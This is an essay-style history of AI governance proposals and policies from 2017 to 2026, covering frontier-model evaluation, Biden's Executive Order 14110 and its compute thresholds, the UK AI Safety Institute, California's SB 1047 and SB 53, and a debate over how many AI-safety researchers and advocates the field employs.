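*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and twenty co-authors published on 24 May, explained that testers would need to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation, and whether it tends to use that capability to cause harm. They would test during training as well as before release. A worrying result would lead the developer to pause training, delay the release or tighten security. The co-authors included Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, who had all commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, and several others who worked at leading AI companies.

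The paper gave regulators a framework for test results, but most of the tests had yet to be built. It is hard to blame the paper's timing on the 2017 advice alone, because some tests, such as whether a model can persuade a person to run malicious code, make little sense until a model can hold a conversation. Work on other tests could have begun earlier, and the legal side of the scheme did not depend on finished tests. A statute can require a developer to run whatever tests an agency later prescribes and to report the results.

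### Britain changes course

Rishi Sunak's government began 2023 with little interest in a special regime for advanced AI. Its white paper of 29 March left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five general principles, and proposed no new law for the time being. In April the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Later that month he appointed Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had publicly called for slowing the race towards superhuman AI.

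The government announced the summit only ten weeks after the white paper. No bill had appeared in that time, and the government did not ask for one. It wanted experts inside the state and early access to the companies' models, which the three developers promised. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark had proposed government teams to measure AI systems, although they had not wanted access to unreleased ones.

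This episode fits Dafoe's idea of readiness much better than the Senate hearing does. Britain needed people who could explain the risks and staff a new body quickly, and the community had spent years training such people. The episode is weaker evidence of readiness if readiness means the ability to impose duties on companies, since a company could withdraw a promise of access at any time.

Matthews (2023), in *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*, reported that Sunak had also suggested a larger idea to President Biden, a "CERN for AI", which would be a shared international laboratory like the one for particle physics in Geneva. In May, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General had taken up the comparison. Critics replied that several countries had acquired nuclear weapons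 despite that agency, and that chips are harder to track than uranium or plutonium. In July, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities tried to move beyond the analogies by asking which jobs an international body could do, such as setting standards, monitoring compliance, and running a joint safety project. This was a sensible start, but Muehlhauser's April complaint still held because no government had a treaty text to consider.

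### July: building blocks and promises

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published on 6 July, came closest to answering Kennedy. It begins by explaining why ordinary product rules may fail. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning. Once a model is in use, its developer may be unable to prevent harm, and once copies have spread through theft or open release, nobody can recall them. This is roughly the kind of work Flynn had hoped for, since it divides a vague worry into separate problems that different rules can address.

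The paper then sets out three building blocks. Experts and officials would develop and update safety standards. Developers would have to register and report to regulators, so that regulators could anticipate new developments, and some authority would enforce compliance. As a first set of standards, the paper recommends assessing risks before release, having outsiders scrutinize models, basing release decisions on the results, and monitoring models after release. According to Matthews, the penalties could range from public criticism to large fines.

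When Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, seven weeks after the Senate hearing, they acknowledged that they could not say exactly which models were dangerous enough to regulate. They suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as one possible threshold but warned that compute is a crude guide. They discussed both a licensing regime and a lighter one in which a supervisor could enforce standards, but did not settle on either. They also worried that strict rules could entrench the largest companies. Congress could have based a bill on the paper, but would have had to choose the agency, the threshold and the form of enforcement itself.

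Yonadav Shavit, a Harvard computer scientist and co-author of the July paper, had examined one part of the machinery more closely, proposing a way to check whether companies obey limits on training. Software built into the chips would save occasional snapshots of the model under training. Companies would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with the records. Regulators would also track chip sales, so that nobody could assemble a large stock of chips without this software. Shavit's scheme specifies who does what, so it counts as a worked-out measure in the sense used here, even though chipmakers would first have had to build the software into their chips and a legislature would have had to require them to.

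The White House moved faster by seeking voluntary commitments. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, promised to test models internally and with outsiders before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The White House had a usable text about eleven weeks after the meeting because it asked for nothing the companies would refuse. In his June letter, Altman had already offered promises on testing, marking content and safety.

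Some of the commitments overlap with GovAI's list of practices, and years of research and private conversation had plausibly made those practices familiar to both sides. But the companies had their own reasons to favour them, and some were already doing red-teaming. The commitments carried no penalties and gave no agency inspection powers. President Biden's executive order would soon turn part of this agenda into binding requirements.

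### How much was ready

Press accounts from that summer describe Washington as short on detail about how to regulate AI. After the May hearing, WorkLife (2023) wrote that the shape of regulation was "still very much unclear". Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* noted that Altman had only "loosely" recommended his licensing scheme. In August Matthews summed up the federal government's proposals as "Principles, rather than programming". He was mainly criticizing officials, but the main proposals from outside government lacked detail in much the same way.

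| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Which models it would cover | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, April | Not specified | $1 billion of compute, as an example | None |
| Marcus's safety review, May | A new agency, with the FDA as a model | Products for very large numbers of people | None |
| Altman's licences, May | A new agency | Those above an unstated level of capability | None |
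| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | A supervisor or a licensing body | Those above 10²⁶ FLOP, as an example | None |
| White House commitments, July | Nobody | Mostly models beyond the best of mid-2023 | Agreed wording, not binding |

None of the five identifies an existing legal power that an agency could use to impose the duties. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal analysis, concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing such models would "almost certainly require new legislation" in the United States, so someone had to write a bill. FLI had drafted articles for the EU a year earlier, so the community could do this, but it had no comparable text to offer in Washington when senators were asking for one.

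The field agreed on more than Flynn or Muehlhauser had found in earlier years. Tests before release, outside audits and some form of registration or licence appear in most of these documents. But FLI wanted training to stop at once, while Muehlhauser thought it more important to be able to slow AI down later, in the most dangerous period. Testing was also easier to agree on because the companies did not object to it.

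A finished bill would not have been guaranteed to pass. Matthews listed several that were already before Congress. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had still not passed. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had a bill for a Federal Digital Platform Commission that would regulate AI along with social media. Senators Ted Budd and Ed Markey wanted the health department to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons, a light requirement that bore directly on an extreme risk. A federal task force had estimated that a shared national computing resource for researchers would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and Congress had shown little interest in paying for it. (Muehlhauser had called that idea unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerous models.) These proposals had text and sponsors but lacked votes. People who think the real shortage was political support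 can fairly ask why another draft would have done better.

The senators who spoke up for a new agency in May had probably not yet committed to any particular version of it, so a clear draft might have influenced what they asked for, even if it did not pass. Matthews describes a precedent that makes the missing draft harder to excuse. In 2017, the year of Flynn's post, the attorney Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain algorithms before companies could release them, much as the FDA approves medicines. He suggested one possible standard, which would require software for a self-driving car to be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle of 2012. Marcus brought a similar idea to the Senate six years later, with no more institutional detail than Tutt had given.

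Tutt's example also shows why the job was difficult. Crashes per mile are easy to count, but no comparable measure exists for a general-purpose model. In 2017 someone could have drafted the agency's powers, the duty to register and the right of appeal, but not the standard a frontier model would have to meet.

### Who got the meetings

Industry also had far more access to officials than civil society or academics did. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 84 (87%) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten, almost as many as all of civil society.

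A count of meetings leaves out the requests that officials turned down. Civil-society groups may have asked often and received few invitations, or they may have had too few staff to ask. Only the second would support the charge that the community had trained too few advocates, and even then the shortage would include many groups that had never heard of Flynn's advice. The count also covers only the Commission, although by 2023 the member states and the European Parliament were deciding much of the AI Act's content.

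In Washington, the White House negotiated its commitments with the companies that would have to meet them, and two of the three witnesses at the Senate hearing on 16 May worked for AI developers. In Europe, at least, access can be compared with preparation. Industry had more meetings with policymakers, but the final Act still included duties on developers of general-purpose models. The groups that wanted those duties had been circulating draft text since 2022.

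## September 2023 to January 2025: which proposals became policy and how they lasted

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, part of which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the legal power that the American proposals of mid-2023 had lacked. Two days later, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The order's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. Britain's testing institute, which could not compel companies to do anything, is still operating in late 2026.

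### The reporting duty

Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as discrimination, jobs, immigration and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2, the part closest to extreme risks, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as broadly capable models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The long-term-risk community had worried about loss of control for years, and federal policy now listed it alongside two established security concerns.

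Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance on testing, this meant the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication. In that first phase, companies did not have to run such tests, and the duty did not stop them from releasing a model that failed them.

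Commerce was to decide which models and computing clusters the duty covered, and to update the conditions regularly. In the meantime it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted as large if its machines, linked by a fast network in one data centre, could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

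10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At a more realistic 40% of its peak speed, the cluster would need 29 days to train a covered model. Under the cluster rule, officials would therefore have learned who could train such a model in about a month, before anyone had done so. The cluster would have required about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

The model threshold was a little under half the computing power that Muehlhauser's $1 billion would have bought. GPT-4 fell well below it by outside estimates, and probably no model released while the order was in force exceeded it. The duty still had some effect because it covered planned training runs.

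The order took its legal power from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. For a separate rule on cloud computing, the order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions. American cloud providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Because the administration relied on existing statutes, it did not need a vote in Congress, but it could only require companies to report information and could not require them to get a licence. Commerce proposed permanent versions of both rules in 2024 but had finished neither when Biden left office.

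### RAND and the origin of 10²⁶

Part of the text came from RAND, a think tank with long-standing ties to the US military. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had left the White House in 2022 to become RAND's president. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft the reporting duty. According to Best of AI's summary of that story, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, the evidence was an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. A RAND spokesman responded that the organisation does research and then shares it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

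A hostile letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website makes the stronger claims that RAND provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, and that the order adopted all six recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress. The letter also acknowledges that RAND described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two sides disagree about how much RAND wrote, but neither denies that it contributed.

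Open Philanthropy had begun supporting RAND by April 2023. On Muehlhauser's recommendation, it later gave another $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Critics see a billionaire's money reaching the White House through a think tank. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, replied in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and his senior staff.

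Whatever one thinks of these connections, they count against the simple claim that AI governance was unready. In April 2023 Muehlhauser knew of no proposal detailed enough for immediate use. Six months later, people at a think tank funded by his employer had helped put one into force. This is close to Dafoe's 2020 prediction that trained people with access would be worth more than plans written in advance. But these people had access to only one administration, and they could use only the powers it already had.

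RAND's role does not explain why the threshold was 10²⁶. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested that number as a possible threshold in July 2023, and the two circles overlapped, so copying is plausible. Different people may also have arrived at it separately, because no other round number would have separated existing models from the next generation: 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-4, and 10²⁷ might have covered nothing for years. A September 2024 Associated Press story carried by Magzter, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, supports this second explanation. It reports that the people behind such rules called them an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best current systems from the next generation.

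### Bletchley and the British institute

At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but took on no legal duties. Sunak turned his government's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and several leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release.

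The institute resembles the measuring teams that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, but this does not prove that ministers took the idea from their paper. Both authors were well placed to pass it on. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive met Sunak in May 2023, and Whittlestone later advised on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had written *Future Proof* for the government.

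The summits' focus moved away from safety within fifteen months. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" with the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance declared, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." That month the British government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. Whittlestone suggests that such a body can outlast the enthusiasm that created it because a government that mainly wants economic growth can use it to spot trends in the technology, and one that worries about foreign attacks can use it for defence. The United States had set up a similar institute in November 2023, and in June 2025 the Trump administration also renamed it instead of closing it.

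Another of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas became a rule in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Commerce restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, again using a threshold of 10²⁶. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.

| Measure | Earlier written proposal | Adopted | Binding? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
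| US reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | October 2023 | Yes | Ended in January 2025 |
| US reports on large clusters | Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 (monitoring of large-scale computing) | October 2023 | Yes | Ended in January 2025 |
| US export controls on model weights | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | January 2025 | Yes | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | British announcement of the summit, June 2023 | November 2023 | No | Later summits moved to other themes |
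| UK AI Safety Institute | Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | November 2023 | No | Operating as the AI Security Institute |
| EU duties on developers of general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute, August 2021 | June 2024 | Yes | In force |

We have direct testimony that outsiders helped write the text for only the first two American and British measures in the table. For the others, the evidence is an earlier document with a similar idea, and sometimes a person who knew both its authors and the officials. The table also shows that the American duties, which relied on presidential powers, ended when the president changed, while the EU's duties remain because they are in legislation.

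### Congress without a statute

Members of Congress had the power to make a duty last, and some wanted to use it. On 26 July 2023 the subcommittee that had heard from Altman in May took testimony from the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The witnesses included people who had thought about extreme risks for years. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told the senators that he studied how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than humans.

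On 8 September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. An independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. Companies would be liable for harm. The senators cited GPT-4 as a model that would need a licence, so their plan went further than Altman's, which exempted current systems. But the framework was a short list of principles, without definitions, a threshold or a budget.

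Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, instead joined another Democrat and two Republicans in holding nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023, for company heads, researchers, unions and civil-rights groups. The senators' roadmap of May 2024 called for $32 billion a year in public spending on non-military AI and left legislation to the committees. It also asked the committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory, which was still unsettled a year after Senator Kennedy had demanded specifics.

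According to Fortune (2023), Politico had found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress away from rules on present harms. The programme gave Congress people who understood AI, but a fellow works for one member or agency and cannot spend the year recruiting co-sponsors or organising constituents, so most of the advocacy was left to others.

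Legal text was missing when interest peaked. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, didn't publish a model bill until 2024. That December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill on extreme risks. Blumenthal and Hawley were interested in testing advanced models but didn't turn that interest into a bill until September 2025. A complete draft in September 2023 would have saved months.

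Having draft bills ready in 2023 might not have produced a law. In 2024 senators from both parties introduced a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in statute, without imposing anything on AI companies. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July, but the full Senate never voted on it. If a bill that mild could not get a vote, a licensing law would have needed far more support than anyone had assembled. By 2024 Congress had the drafts it had lacked in 2023, but it did not have enough votes to pass them or leaders willing to schedule those votes.

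### SB 1047: a bill that reached the governor

California's legislators got much further. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, KQED reported. Many companies had already promised to test their models before release, but no law required them to (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

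The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, co-sponsored the bill and supplied much of its detail. It had no separate lobbying arm until policymakers asked for help. A hostile Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, quotes the group's Nathan Calvin as saying that inquiries from Wiener and others had created a need for "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". The lack of a lobbying arm was a form of unreadiness, but the group overcame it quickly, since the legislature passed the bill within seven months of its introduction.

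*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts, gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. In a poll whose question was written jointly by supporters and opponents to avoid bias, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it. To win over a progressive group, Economic Security Project Action, the sponsors had added a public computing cluster for researchers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill. According to Pluribus News, a Senate analysis listed more than three opponents for every supporter, although such a tally counts organisations and is weak evidence of voters' views.

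Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters of the bill did not believe him. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful, but did not accept that he thought it too narrow. Others attributed the veto to the influence of wealthy technology investors, though their evidence was circumstantial.

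AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* makes a more straightforward case for the veto, arguing that slowing AI because of hypothetical risks is costly and that strong models are the best defence against misuse. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought the bill was much more ambitious than its supporters admitted. He noted in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it would have required data centres to check who their customers were, a major duty that hardly anyone had debated. If he was right, SB 1047 is some evidence that legislators working fast can overlook parts of their own bill.

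*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says the bill was defeated because its opponents had spent decades building political influence and its supporters were new to politics. This is a clear admission in favor of critics of the 2017 advice. Yet the supporters had text, sponsors, allies and a majority in both chambers, and lost because the governor vetoed the bill. More years of lobbying might have given them a better hearing in his office, but nobody can know whether that would have been enough.

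### Did the order make AI safety partisan?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through an order that cancelled many of Biden's actions at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Flynn had feared in 2017 that early policy would be too hard to undo, but the opposite was true of Executive Order 14110, and the months of work that went into it produced only a short period of reporting.

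A backlash could do more lasting damage. In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, published an essay in favour of immediate advocacy, and readers argued with him about the order. One thought that advocates had taken technical, seemingly neutral proposals to the people then in power, and that Biden turned Republicans against a subject on which they had no fixed view just by adopting a few of them. Another thought Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden had supported. Green-Lowe agreed with the second reader. He said the Republican staff he had met, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the new administration's position.

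Green-Lowe nevertheless thought it had been careless to push for an executive order, because only one party can support it. He wanted advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties. He also thought the order had improved safety too little to justify the political drawbacks, since a company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway. A reader replied that many people had expected nothing from Congress, so the White House appealed to anyone who thought time was short. The reader also argued that the order had made safety tests more prominent, and that a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them.

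The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The second complaint fits the sections on discrimination much better than Section 4.2, which covers training runs, so Trump would probably have revoked the order even without that section. But the letter to RAND attacks the way outsiders had shaped Section 4 itself, so part of the hostility was a reaction to how the long-term-risk community had gained its influence.

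On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily let the government test new frontier models for cyber risks before release. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the new order does not introduce licensing or restore the binding duty to report. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* treats it as a defeat for opponents of regulation. Shortly before, Trump had declined to sign an earlier version, which a source quoted by Lawfare dismissed as "just something doomers wanted". The first reader was right that the subject had acquired a partisan label, but the opposition partly gave way after sixteen months, when officials had become alarmed about what the models could do.

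Green-Lowe's alternative was also hard to carry out in autumn 2023, because Blumenthal and Hawley, the bipartisan partnership he wanted, had no bill for advocates to support. Some advocates could have helped them write one while others worked on the executive order. Choosing the White House first was a mistake only if it used up people or goodwill that the bill needed.

### The threshold's critics

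Biden's order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Support for the idea was broader than the later dispute suggests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government had mostly agreed on. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, welcomed the threshold as the light-touch way to single out a few laboratories for special oversight.

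The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10²⁶ turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. That is a good objection to a ban, but the order only required a report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the more serious problem that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a rule based on the model's training can soon go out of date.

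DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how soon. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute set as the American threshold, yet it matched many of the leading systems of mid-2024 on standard tests. Newsom's warning about smaller models therefore seems more reasonable than his critics allowed, even if it was not his real reason for the veto. The threshold still had some use, because the most capable models tended to use the most compute, but a number chosen in 2023 could miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

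Biden's drafters had anticipated this by making the number temporary and telling Commerce to update it. LawAI, a legal research institute, also accepts that any threshold will become obsolete and recommends letting officials change it quickly, but it still prefers compute thresholds to ones based on the developer's size. Under the June 2026 order, agencies will instead set the threshold with a classified test of a model's cyber abilities (DLA Piper, 2026). In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, Ball bets that they are keeping it secret because they will fail to agree on anything better than 10²⁶.

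### Do failed bills hurt later ones?

Soon after Newsom's veto, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the defeat could damage safety legislation everywhere. Cautious governments could now point out that even California, a rich state that regulates readily, had rejected such a bill. Foreign officials might doubt that their own rules would work if the state where most developers are based would not help to enforce them. Opponents of any later bill with a compute threshold could quote Newsom against it.

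Leicht thought polarisation was the hardest of these effects to reverse. Until 2024 advocates could present safety rules as common sense that even company leaders accepted. The fight over SB 1047 united companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics in opposition. A law would have been worth that opposition, but the veto left advocates with organised opponents and no law. He added that this did not prove the strategy wrong from the start.

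Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, written from the opposing side, supports part of this. It describes a political vacuum before SB 1047, in which industry and mainstream academics had little reason to approach legislators. If so, the first bill could catch opponents by surprise in a way no later bill could, so the choice of that bill mattered more than Green-Lowe allowed.

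Green-Lowe replied that the opposition would have appeared whenever someone introduced a serious bill. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at four companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. He argued that most would have had their jobs without any debate on AI safety, and that at least one was bound to notice a bill that took months to pass. He also argued against waiting, because people would doubt the sincerity of advocates who warned of disaster for years without proposing a law, and because advocates improve mainly by practising. At the time of the veto, he suggested in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that the bill's failure might spur Congress to act.

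After his veto, Newsom appointed experts to study frontier models, and Wiener drew on their report for a new California bill, SB 53. The opposition was ready, as Leicht had expected. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. But Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would formalise what companies already did, as Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

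| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
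| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. LawAI found that one critic's objections to it largely repeated those to SB 1047, such as that its terms were vague and the state lacked the means to enforce it. Opponents did reuse their arguments, but California and New York legislated anyway, and California kept the compute threshold. The veto's clearest effect was to weaken California's next law, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't require an outside auditor to check that they follow them.

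## 2025 and 2026: the argument that advocates were too few

After the veto of SB 1047, some people in the long-term-risk community concluded that the field lacked people who could win political fights. Jason Green-Lowe made the fullest case for this in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts. He argued that the field employed too many researchers and too few people to take their ideas to politicians. His Center for AI Policy was about to run out of money, so he stood to gain if donors agreed with him.

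### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance in the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He classified people by job title, using the public websites of relevant organisations and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to the work they supported.

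He included only people who seemed to favour some active governance of AI, and generally judged location by where their employer was based. He left out government employees, technical alignment researchers, most professors and students, and anyone who worked on recruiting, fundraising or conferences. He also left out his own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, a research group that mainly tracks trends in AI. The table shows how including some of these people changes the ratio.

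| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's own | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Green-Lowe left out his own staff, which made the imbalance look larger, but researchers outnumber advocates by at least three to one in every version of the count. He didn't publish the list of names because many organisations in the field prefer a low profile, but he offered to show it privately to people with a specific concern. Other readers cannot check how he classified anyone, though he wrote that compiling the list from public information took him only a few hours.

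Job titles are a rough guide to what people do, and many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8. At the same effectiveness, researchers would have to spend about 48% of their time on advocacy for research and advocacy to balance. He also suggested that researchers who believe they influence policy test that belief by asking which officials they have spoken to that month and what those officials will now do differently.

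Excluding government employees is a more serious problem. Green-Lowe left them out because they are not supposed to promote particular policies. But the long-term-risk community influenced American policy most clearly through former CSET staff in the Biden administration, whom this method omits, and through RAND, which he would class mainly as research.

A count made in 2025 is also weak evidence about the years before ChatGPT. Most of the organisations in the field were less than five years old by then, and GovAI had only nine core researchers in 2020. Green-Lowe wrote that a decade earlier the community had been "absolutely right to be focused on research", because a new field needs abstract work to establish its concepts, but he thought large lobbying efforts should have begun "a few years ago". His complaint is therefore that people kept following the original advice to put research first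 after it had served its purpose.

### Surveyors and builders

The ratio is only a problem if a different one would work better. Green-Lowe's argument that one would starts with an analogy to construction. A crew of 1,000 should have a full-time surveyor, because a better layout makes everyone more productive, but if two friends are building houses on their own, neither should spend the year surveying. Support work becomes more valuable as the team it supports grows, and he saw governance research as support for advocates.

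A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers. Suppose that advocacy does more harm than good until there are *r* researchers to work out what to ask for, and that each further researcher makes every advocate more useful by the same amount. The total benefit is then proportional to

*A* × (*R* − *r*).

For a fixed number of people, this product is largest when its two factors are equal, so the ideal number of advocates is *R* − *r*. If *r* is zero, the field should have as many advocates as researchers. If advocates would do some good even without researchers, *r* is negative and advocates should be the majority. Green-Lowe held this view because he thought almost any safety law would be better than the existing rules. The split he counted between researchers and advocates would be ideal if *r* were about 147.

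The disagreement is therefore about how much research advocates need before they can be trusted to help, the same uncertainty that held Muehlhauser back in 2020. The model leaves out that research stays useful for years. An advocate in 2025 can use a paper from 2018, so a field can move people out of research once it has built up a stock of findings. The model also leaves out research that helps companies or civil servants directly.

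Green-Lowe ranked work by its distance from the goal of changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Persuading a legislator is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on a proposal is three, and general theory is four or more. He placed debates about the right FLOP threshold three steps away, and thought a field with about 60 advocates could hardly spare anyone for them. Yet *Frontier AI Regulation*, which would also be three steps away on this scale, may have supplied the threshold in Biden's order within four months.

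### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe called a policy "orphaned" if researchers had proposed it but nobody had worked it out fully and taken it to someone with the power to adopt it. He listed eleven. A 2020 GovAI paper, for instance, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share most of the profits from a transformative system with the rest of humanity. It included possible profit brackets, like those of an income tax, but no clause that a company could add to its charter. According to Green-Lowe, nobody had since written such a clause or asked a particular company to adopt one.

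Another proposal, from LawAI in 2021, was for the US government to promise not to prosecute AI developers under competition law for meeting to agree on minimum safety standards. Green-Lowe noted that nobody had drafted a letter for the Justice Department's head of antitrust to sign.

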